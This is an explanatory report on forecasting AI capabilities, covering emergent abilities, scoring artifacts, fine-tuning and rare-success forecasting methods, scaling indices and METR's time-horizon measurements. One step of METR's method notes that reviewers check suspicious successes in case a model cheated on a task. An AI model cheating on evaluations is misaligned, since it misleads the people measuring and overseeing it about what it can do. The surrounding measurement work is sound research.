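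On MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers repeated the analysis with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option stayed flat above the threshold and rose below it. The Brier score did improve earlier, but only towards 0.75, the value for a model that gives all four options equal probability:

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model can reach that value by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without learning which answers are right.

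If η is the threshold and the loss follows L(N) = E + (N₀/N)^α for models of N parameters trained on a fixed amount of data, a model rises above guessing once

N > N₀·(η − E)^(−1/α)

A smooth improvement in loss can therefore make a capability appear suddenly at a particular model size. That size is very sensitive to the threshold η. With invented values of E = 1.7 and α = 0.3, lowering η from 2.2 to 2.1 roughly doubles the number of parameters required. Forecasters learn η only when some model crosses it. They can then predict which other models will cross it, as long as the training text stays the same.

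Du and colleagues provide strong evidence that scores can rise sharply once the loss reaches a threshold, but weaker evidence that the underlying knowledge does. On MMLU, a model must give the letter of the right option. Bhagia and colleagues found measurable progress in small models when they scored the full text of each answer instead. A model may therefore know something about the subject before it can handle the format, and practice on test-like questions can make the apparent jump come earlier. GSM8K has no lettered options, but its problems take several steps and only the final answer gets credit. Du and colleagues did not apply a continuous measure to it.

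### The same training, with different results

Most studies train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they taught small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds per size, and at many sizes the models fell into two groups. Some had learned a method that works on longer numbers, while the rest mostly failed.

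The proportion of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could easily see a jump. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five sizes, and a successful model scores 80% while a failed one scores zero. The average score rises evenly from 8% to 72%, but a single series of models, one per size, might score 0%, 0%, 80%, 80% and 80%. Another series might jump at a different size, or go back down.

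The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst token of each answer, so strict scoring did not cause the split. There was also a real minimum size. No single-layer model could handle the longer numbers, and successful models appeared suddenly at three layers, but most models did not succeed until well past that size. An estimate of the minimum size from a single series of models would therefore usually be too high.

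Repeating the full training of a large language model this many times would be too expensive, so the researchers instead took Qwen2.5, a family of open models, randomly reset the final attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each setting. When MMLU made up 5% of the training text, nearly all copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the guessing rate. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored at about the guessing rate or better. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, consistently reached that level at 10%.

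The groups near zero had failed to give valid multiple-choice answers, so this experiment mostly measured whether models had learned a format. A third experiment tested something closer to a real skill, turning English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Most six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, while some learned the wrong rule and scored zero. Three-layer models learned neither rule consistently and clustered around 70%.

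In the Qwen experiment, the MMLU results were split, but the 80 pretraining losses formed a single smooth cluster. For an ability like this, even a perfect forecast of the loss would give only a probability that the model acquires it. A company that trains its largest model once will see only one outcome from that distribution.

### Jumps during a single training run

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined when emergent capabilities appear during training. It used Pythia, a set of open models with saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task, the model sees the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. Some of the smallest models never learned it, but all ten did at 160 million parameters and all ten did at 410 million.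 Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between seeds. The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then shot up between two neighbouring checkpoints.

The researchers also found that changes in the model's attention heads likely caused the jump. These heads determine which earlier tokens the model draws on when predicting the next one. Around the time of the jump, some heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the tokens the task required. For the repetition task, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied.

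To test whether these patterns mattered, they took the checkpoint just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in some of its heads with those from the checkpoint just after it, leaving everything else unchanged. With up to 16 heads changed, the earlier model recovered most of the later model's performance. It already had most of what the task required and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. This is stronger evidence than a sharp bend in a curve, because the researchers produced the ability by intervening.

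Experiments on artificial data suggest why the wait can be long. Models went more steps without progress when the relevant information was hidden in a longer sequence, and at the longest length none had learned the task after 10,000 steps. Biasing the models' attention towards the right places let them learn the same task almost immediately. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that all the Pythia models they tested have fewer than a billion parameters and that the tasks are elementary. It is unknown whether writing a working program or planning an attack on a computer network depends on a similar bottleneck.

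### Scale, training and releases

*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the claim that an ability emerges is incomplete until it specifies what is growing, which questions count and how the researcher measures success. People use "emerge" for at least three different events.

A *jump with scale* is a difference between finished models of different sizes that were trained in the same way. Wei and colleagues showed that scores can jump this way, and that extending a flat line would have missed it. Their critics showed that many such jumps come from the scoring rule or from too few test questions, and that a finer measure often shows progress in smaller models. Neither side has a general method for predicting which tasks will still jump under a finer measure. Repeated runs also show that naming a critical size from one model per size is risky.

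*Jumps during training* happen within one model. There is good evidence for them in small models, and they are compatible with smooth scaling laws because many abrupt gains can average out to a smooth curve. The changes inside the model may also be less sudden than the changes in its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, notes that behaviour and internal mechanisms need not change at the same time, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports an internal precursor that forms before one jump.

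The public sees *jumps between model releases*, which can happen without emergence. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo did their tests in 2023, OpenAI offered GPT-3 models with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters but none in between. An ability that grew steadily over that 26-fold range would have seemed to appear suddenly. If per-token accuracy had risen from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of correct ten-token answers would have risen from 11% to 60%. Successive releases usually also differ in training data, post-training and tools, so a sudden improvement between them doesn't show which difference caused it, or whether anything changed abruptly during training.

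## Can a capability be predicted before any model shows it?

Forecasters can sometimes predict a capability before any model shows it, but so far only a short distance ahead. If every existing model scores no better than guessing on a test, a forecaster can't tell when a future model will do better by extending the curve of scores, because the curve is flat. This is true whether the later jump comes from the scoring rule or from the model itself. The forecaster needs another quantity that is already changing while the score stays flat. Researchers have looked for one in fine-tuned models, in very rare successes and in the inner workings of models during training.

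### Fine-tuning on the task

A weak model that fails a task when it gets only a prompt may beat guessing after fine-tuning on examples of the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this into a forecasting method. The more examples they used, the weaker the models that rose above chance. They therefore fine-tuned on smaller and smaller amounts of data, tracked how the point of emergence moved back towards stronger models, and extrapolated to a model with no fine-tuning. Their formulas are

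score = B + A·max(E(D) − L, 0)

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

L is the model's pretraining loss and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The score stays at its floor B until the loss falls to E(D), then rises with slope A. The researchers fit A, B, k, α and C to the results of many fine-tuning runs. Because log 0 is undefined, they can't set D to 0, so they extrapolate to the number of worked examples an ordinary model gets in its prompt, which is five for MMLU. With invented values of k = 0.02, α = 1.5 and C = 1.8, the score starts to rise at a loss of 2.36 with 10,000 examples, 2.16 with 1,000 and 1.84 with five.

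The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four tests, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed near chance throughout training, while the larger two rose above it. The researchers fitted the curve using only six to nine checkpoints of the smallest model, then used the larger models to find the loss at which each capability emerged. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of that loss.

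| Test | Error of the forecast, in nats | Furthest successful forecast, in compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

For the last column, the researchers left out more and more of the later checkpoints. They then compared the compute used to train the best remaining checkpoint with the compute used to train the earliest model to perform above chance. The GSM8K figure is a little lucky, since the forecast succeeded with four checkpoints left out but narrowly failed with three.

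A tolerance of 0.1 nats is also generous. In Meta's LLaMA 2 family, the models with 34 and 70 billion parameters differ in loss by only 0.075 nats, so a forecast for models of about that size could be off by more than a factor of two in model size and still count as a success. Most of the errors in the table are much smaller than the tolerance.

The method fails badly when data are sparse. Without the three smallest fine-tuning sets, the forecast missed by 0.99 nats on CommonsenseQA and 1.51 on CoLA. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples of examples for each amount of data. On CommonsenseQA, using only one set of samples gave an error of 0.04 nats, while using only the other gave 1.56. The 90% range around the bad forecast excluded the true value by a wide margin, so the method's uncertainty estimate did not reveal the error.

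Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the largest LLaMA 2 model solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model trained on the same data would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Another way of estimating the uncertainty gave a wider range of 225 to 830 billion.

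Why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence is unclear. It may speed up a change that would have come later, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. On MMLU, even a tightly restricted update to the weights had nearly the full effect, while changing the number of examples in the prompt had almost none. The researchers expect the method to work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and say it may not work for models with a different architecture or training method.

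Other researchers have looked for early signals that don't require fine-tuning. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes using simpler tasks whose scores correlate with later performance on the harder task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes rBridge, a 2026 method that uses a leading model's written reasoning to weight a small model's loss, so that the loss follows performance on the target task more closely. According to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026), emergent tasks remain an important difficulty for any experiment on small models.

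### Measuring very rare successes

A score of zero can hide a small success rate. Suppose a model answers each question on a 200-question test correctly once in 10,000 tries. If it takes the test once, the chance of even one correct answer is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200 ≈ 2%

Suppose a model succeeds on an average of one attempt in 10,000. If researchers ask it each question on a 200-question test once, it will almost certainly score zero. A model three times as good would also score zero 94% of the time, so researchers cannot tell the two apart by their scores. If they instead ask each question 10,000 times, the first model will succeed about 200 times in two million attempts and the better one about 600 times. Chance typically moves the first count by about 14, so the difference is unmistakable.

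Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, built a forecasting method on this idea. Their procedure, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until a fixed number of them pass, usually one or two, and gives up after about 100,000 attempts. If r answers pass in K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. For a model with N parameters, they expect the rate to follow

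success rate = e^(−c·N^(−α))

This is Krajewski and colleagues' law for accuracy, with model size replacing compute. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the negative logarithm of the success rate by the same factor. If a small model succeeds once in 10,000 tries and one ten times as large succeeds once in 500, the negative logarithms are 9.21 and 6.21, a ratio of 0.675. The next tenfold increase should then give a success rate of 1.5%, and the one after that 5.9%. Both models used for this forecast would usually have scored zero on a single pass through the 200-question test.

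Hu and colleagues trained two series of models and predicted the success rates of the largest, with 2.4 billion parameters, from models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion. The best of their four results was on the programming test HumanEval, where they predicted 5.987% for one series and the true rate was 5.990%. On Emoji Movie, where the model has to name a film from a row of emoji, they predicted 0.311% and the true rate was 0.261%, an error of 19%. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest.

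The trend can change as models grow. On five of eight tasks that ask models to follow unusual patterns, success rates improved faster and faster with model size, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. One proposed explanation is that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, with a better one taking over at larger sizes. The curves for these tasks were fitted to results that were already known and were not forecasts.

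Repeated sampling only works on tasks that a program can check and that a model can't pass by guessing, which excludes ordinary multiple-choice tests. Even with free-form answers, very rare successes can be flukes. Hu and colleagues removed films such as "It" from Emoji Movie because a model could produce the title by chance. Two million attempts may be practical when a small model writes short answers, but not when each attempt takes an agent several hours.

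Even forecasts that count rare successes are reliable only over a limited range of compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* tested forecasts of a 12-billion-parameter model's performance on GSM8K, using models from the same family trained with less compute. With one or a hundred attempts per problem, the forecasts based on compute were reliable only if the best of these models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, it needed about a thirtieth.

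Related work predicts what the same model will do when people use it more. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimated success over many attempts from a small number of samples. The usual method extends a power law and sometimes predicts success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues instead estimated how difficulty varies across problems and used most of their samples on the hardest ones, which gave better forecasts. They had 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, so they could not check success rates below about one in 10,000.

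In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues applied similar reasoning to harmful outputs. For each query in a small sample, they measured the probability that the model would produce a harmful output. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Developers can use this method to anticipate harmful outputs from a model they are about to release, provided users send the same kinds of queries as those sampled, but it does not predict what the next model will be able to do.

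### Warning signs during training

A forecaster can also look inside a model while it trains. Gunner Levi Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* studied induction, the ability to recognise a repeated sequence and copy what came next. Before a model can do this, one of its attention heads usually learns to look at the previous token. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed and raised an alarm when this precursor passed a set strength. Induction appeared a median of 975 steps after the alarm, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

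Howe then fixed the rule that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and published it before training any of the test models. All ten outcomes fell inside the predicted intervals in a wider model with less repetition in its training text, as did nine of ten in a new artificial language.

To test for false alarms, Howe also trained control models in which induction could not develop, because their training text contained no repetition or they had only one layer. The alarm never went off in 21 control runs. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for a reason other than induction, and the alarm went off in all ten control runs. A stricter rule, which also required a slight improvement in the model's behaviour, removed these false alarms and still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

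The fixed interval also depended on the learning rate. Halving the rate made the gap between the alarm and the appearance of induction 2.3 times as long. Howe replaced the interval with a proportional rule, in which induction appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. Induction appeared within that range in all five new runs at another learning rate.

These tests were unusually careful, but the models had two layers and were small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. The precursor also came first in three families of public models, but with one run per configuration, researchers could not test the timing of individual runs. Researchers already knew what precedes induction, but nobody knows the precursors of most capabilities that worry evaluators. A large developer also trains its biggest model once and has no control runs in which the capability is blocked. Even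 if the method worked at that scale, the warning would come during training, after the developer had committed much of the money.

### When today's models show no trace

All of these methods assume that a future capability leaves a measurable trace in current models. Repeated failure doesn't prove that the trace is absent. If a model fails K independent attempts, its true success rate is probably below 3/K (with 95% confidence), so 100,000 failures still allow a rate of nearly 3 in 100,000. But forecasters need a trace they can measure, and on three of Hu and colleagues' eight tasks, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Even a measurable trace may not show a useful trend. In the small models that Baherwani and colleagues studied, the probability of the right answer stayed very low until just before it jumped.

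Reinforcement learning gives some reason to expect an early trace of a capability, because in its usual form it strengthens successful attempts and so needs some to occur. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that the reasoning of models trained this way stayed within the limits of their base models. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that base models that solved more problems in repeated attempts generally solved more after reinforcement learning. In an artificial setting, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) estimated before training how many groups of attempts would include a success with a new behaviour. Models learned the behaviour only if that number was high enough. But the fitted relationship did not hold for new model sizes, so it can't yet be used to forecast what a larger model will learn.

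Other training methods can extend a model's abilities further. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Reinforcement learning added little on tasks that pretraining had already covered well, but it extended a model's abilities when the tasks were less familiar and only slightly too hard. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combined reinforcement learning with guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the model's limit, and success over 256 attempts improved in three model families. In *KARL* (2026), a trained agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. This is only limited evidence of a new ability, because a model with a 1% success rate fails all sixteen attempts 85% of the time.

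*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the clearest counterexample, using programming problems that a model had never solved in repeated attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems, and then its success rate rose suddenly. By the end, it could solve nearly all of them within the allowed number of attempts. The partial credit shows that the model had a trace of the capability that counting complete solutions could not reveal. A forecaster who relied on that count and assumed the usual training method would have predicted no progress.

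## Can the trend across past models predict the next one?

The trend across past models can roughly predict the next one several months ahead. In backtests, which fit a method on older models and predict newer ones, the better methods typically miss the scores of record-setting models by eight to ten percentage points. Longer-range forecasts depend mostly on the assumed rate of progress, and plausible rates lead to very different results.

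The methods described so far need either small models trained the same way as the large one or access to the large model's training run. Outsiders usually have neither, and most leading developers no longer publish even their training compute. But outsiders do have release dates and test scores for thousands of models.

### A few numbers behind many scores

Forecasting from this record depends on different benchmarks measuring some of the same things. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a great deal of overlap among eight benchmarks, ranging from general knowledge and common sense to mathematics and programming. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families. This method finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, then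 a second combination that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on.

The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the top three for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first component as general ability because it averages all eight scores, giving the most weight to school mathematics and general knowledge. The second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

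Within a family of models, each component S rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ_f·log C + ν_f

The two constants θ_f and ν_f are specific to the family f. Some families gain much more from compute than others. The same proportional increase in compute raised the first component nearly four times as much in the Llama 2 family as in the older OPT family. For a harder test, such as one for agents, the predicted error rate E is

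σ⁻¹(E) = β·S + α

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and σ⁻¹ is its inverse. If S has several components, β·S is their weighted sum. The constants α and β are the same for every family, so a forecaster can fit them to models from many developers at once. Forecasters don't need to know a model's compute, because they can calculate S from the model's public scores.

Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on two collections of agent tasks, although OpenAI never published the model's training compute. They fitted their formula using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also predicted several emergent abilities using models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPT-4 already existed at the time, but they published their fitted formulas so that others could check them on later models.

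Calculating S requires first testing the new model on the simpler benchmarks. The method therefore predicts a model's results on expensive tests from its results on cheap ones, but it does not predict how good next year's models will be.

### Forecasting from release dates

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, wanted forecasts for models that nobody had tested, so they started from quantities that a forecaster can choose in advance: the release date or the training compute. From each, they either predicted a benchmark score directly with a sigmoid or used a measure of general ability as an intermediate step:

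z = c·x + d

score = σ(e·z + f)

Here x is the date or the logarithm of compute, z is general ability, and the other letters are fitted constants. For z they tried Ruan's first component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. Combining the two inputs with three routes to the score gave six methods.

They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. To predict each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups. They counted only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or, in the compute version, no model with less compute) had beaten. The table gives the root-mean-square error over six benchmarks, in percentage points.

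| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release dates can give better forecasts than compute, and Pimpale and colleagues suggest this is because dates reflect better training methods as well as growing compute. A forecast from dates therefore assumes that spending and invention will continue at their past pace. The ranking of the six forecasting methods is uncertain because few models in each group were at the frontier.

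They then forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench. They used the method based on Elo ratings, which were public for almost all leading models. For January 2026, they predicted 54% with a plain harness, which provided a command line, Python and a file editor, and 87% with the best available harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their plain harness but 62% in the best public one, which was already higher than the plain-harness forecast for 2026.

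By August 2025 the best score was about 75%, according to a comment by Aaron Staley in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast of 87% was about six points too high, which is within the method's usual error. The plain-harness forecast is harder to check because it assumed the researchers' own harness, whose message and token limits don't apply to published results.

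### The best score that compute can buy

A developer with a fixed budget has a different question: how well could a model of this size do after good post-training? An average over existing models is not much help, since two models built on the same base can score very differently. The single best result may be a fluke. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given pretraining compute fall below:

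q(C) = y₀ + L·σ(a + β·log₁₀ C)

The floor is y₀ and the ceiling is y₀ + L. At 10^24 FLOPs, the fitted curves give 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions; 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark; and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

To test whether the curves last, Zhang and colleagues divided thousands of open models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and checked it against the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the old curve stayed within two points of the intended 98%. These were GPQA, the reasoning collection BBH, the harder knowledge test MMLU-Pro and MuSR, which poses reasoning problems as stories. A two-point error can mean that 4% of new models beat the curve instead of the intended 2%. The check also covered only the range of compute that the two periods shared, so it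 doesn't show that the curves can be extended to models trained with more compute.

The curve for mathematics kept moving. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated best score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data, while on MMLU-Pro it rose only from 15% to 52%. Part of both increases may come from extra compute, since developers now train small models on much more text. But post-training probably explains much of the difference between the two increases, because base models were already close to the MMLU-Pro curve but far below what post-training could achieve on mathematics.

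The researchers also tested about 2,400 models that were not on the original leaderboard, some released as late as March 2026. The old curves still held as upper limits on most tests, with the main exceptions again in mathematics. A compute budget seems to predict the best attainable score well when a test depends mainly on knowledge, but poorly when developers are still finding better ways to teach the skill.

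### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

One benchmark is useful for tracking progress for only a few years. Early models all fail it and later ones all pass. A capability index connects easy and hard benchmarks so that the trend can continue from one to the next. The usual tool is item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Its basic formula is

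P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The same formula can describe the score on a whole benchmark, with one a and one b for each benchmark.

Suppose an easy benchmark has b = 0, a hard one has b = 4, and a = 1 for both.

| Ability θ | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
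|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

A model that scored 88% on the easy test alone has an ability of 2, and one that scored 50% on the hard test alone has an ability of 4. The two can be compared even though they were never run on the same test. This works only if enough other models were run on both tests, because their results determine how far apart the two difficulties are.

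The index also gives forecasters a straighter line to extend. If the best model's ability is now 2 and rises by 1.5 a year, it will be 3.5 in a year, and the score on the hard benchmark will be σ(−0.5), or 38%. Someone looking only at the hard benchmark would have seen its score rise from 2% to 12%, and would have had little idea how fast it was about to climb.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known index that combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that Epoch doesn't tie the index to any outside quantity. This lets the index include many kinds of benchmark but makes its scores harder to interpret. An employer can't tell from a five-point rise, for example, which jobs a model can now do.

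Using an index also requires assuming that one number can describe a model. Ruan's first component suggests this is a reasonable approximation, but it leaves out about a fifth of the variation. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, in newer models, three components explained about 95% of the variation and only the first clearly rose with compute. The index of a model trained heavily for mathematics may therefore overstate its ability in other areas. An index also stops rising once models reach the ceiling of every benchmark in it, so somebody has to keep adding harder tests.

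### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, expresses ability in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and the statistical papers on it describe the calculation as follows.

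1. **Collect tasks.** The version of the suite in use until late 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours, and a program can score the result.
2. **Time people on them.** METR pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks there are no usable timings, and METR relies on other estimates, mostly by experts.
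3. **Run the model.** Each model attempts each task several times in a harness. Reviewers check suspicious successes in case the model cheated.
4. **Fit a curve.** METR fits the chance of success on a task of length t with

   P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

The fitted value h is the 50% horizon, since the two logarithms cancel when t = h. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR then plots the logarithm of h against release date and fits a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

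Step 4 is item response theory with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty b, so difficulty doesn't have to be estimated. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, h·(1/4)^(1/β). A model with h = 5 hours and β = 0.86 has an 80% chance of success on one-hour tasks, 50% on five-hour tasks and 20% on 25-hour tasks.

The name "time horizon" misleads people because a five-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people in the comparison are new to the task, like a freshly hired contractor, so they need longer than someone who already knows the project. A model's success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a five-hour horizon doesn't give it an even chance on every five-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks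 that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon also doesn't automatically apply to other kinds of work. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that company data show much shorter horizons on real tasks.

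### Seven months or 3.6?

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The 80% horizon was about a fifth as long but followed a similar trend. An estimate using only data from 2023 to 2025 and excluding the shortest tasks came within 11% of the long-run rate.

Later estimates were faster. METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), put the doubling time at 3.6 months. If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

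h = h₀·2^(m/d)

Starting from five hours, the two doubling times give:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| 3.6 months | 50 hours | about 500 hours |

Two forecasters start from the same model and assume exponential growth. One expects that after two years models will manage tasks of a little over a working week, and the other expects tasks of about three months.

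To choose between the rates, a forecaster has to judge which part of the past the future will resemble. The long-run rate uses more data, but most of it comes from models developed before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became so important. The recent rate reflects current methods, but it comes from a shorter period and may be temporary. When METR (2026) revised the suite in January, it reported that the trend was also somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

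Growth in time horizons may not be exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. But Jonas Moss reanalysed the revised data in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) and found that four trend shapes fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A good fit to past horizons is therefore weak evidence about horizons several years ahead.

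### How reliable are the horizons?

The estimate for any one model is much less certain than it looks on the smooth chart. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) examined each step of the calculation in a research note and found that the main source of uncertainty is the choice of tasks, which often shifts the horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

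The shape of the fitted curve can also distort the estimated horizon. METR's researchers altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its record improved, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. In the real data, the model had occasionally failed very easy tasks. Those failures made the fitted curve slope down more gently, which kept the predicted success rate above 50% for longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

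The 80% horizon has a related weakness, because its formula has only two fitted numbers and can't describe the top and bottom of the curve separately. A model that improves on the hardest tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, even if it hasn't become worse at anything (METR, 2026).

The human times used to measure task length are another source of error. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. In the January version of the suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The most extreme values in noisy data are likely to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably somewhat shorter than they appear. One rough correction would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out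 anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages their times, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift all horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

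A trend can survive errors of this size because of the logarithm. If every horizon is too high by a factor k, then

log(k·h) = log k + log h

Multiplying every horizon by k moves the whole line up by log k and leaves its slope unchanged. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about eight months at the original rate and four months at the recent one. That shift is tolerable for many purposes, but small errors in the doubling time compound. In the central forecast, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, a five-hour horizon grows to 50 hours in a year. If the true doubling time is 10% longer or shorter, the horizon grows to 41 or 65 hours instead.

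ErnestScribbler also points out a possible bias that we can't test for with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. The error would grow with task length and change the slope.

### Does twice the human time mean twice the difficulty?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f:

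log-odds of success = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The shape of f was fitted to the data, with the constraint that it never decrease. The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person 20 minutes were, on average, hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take three. Progress from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

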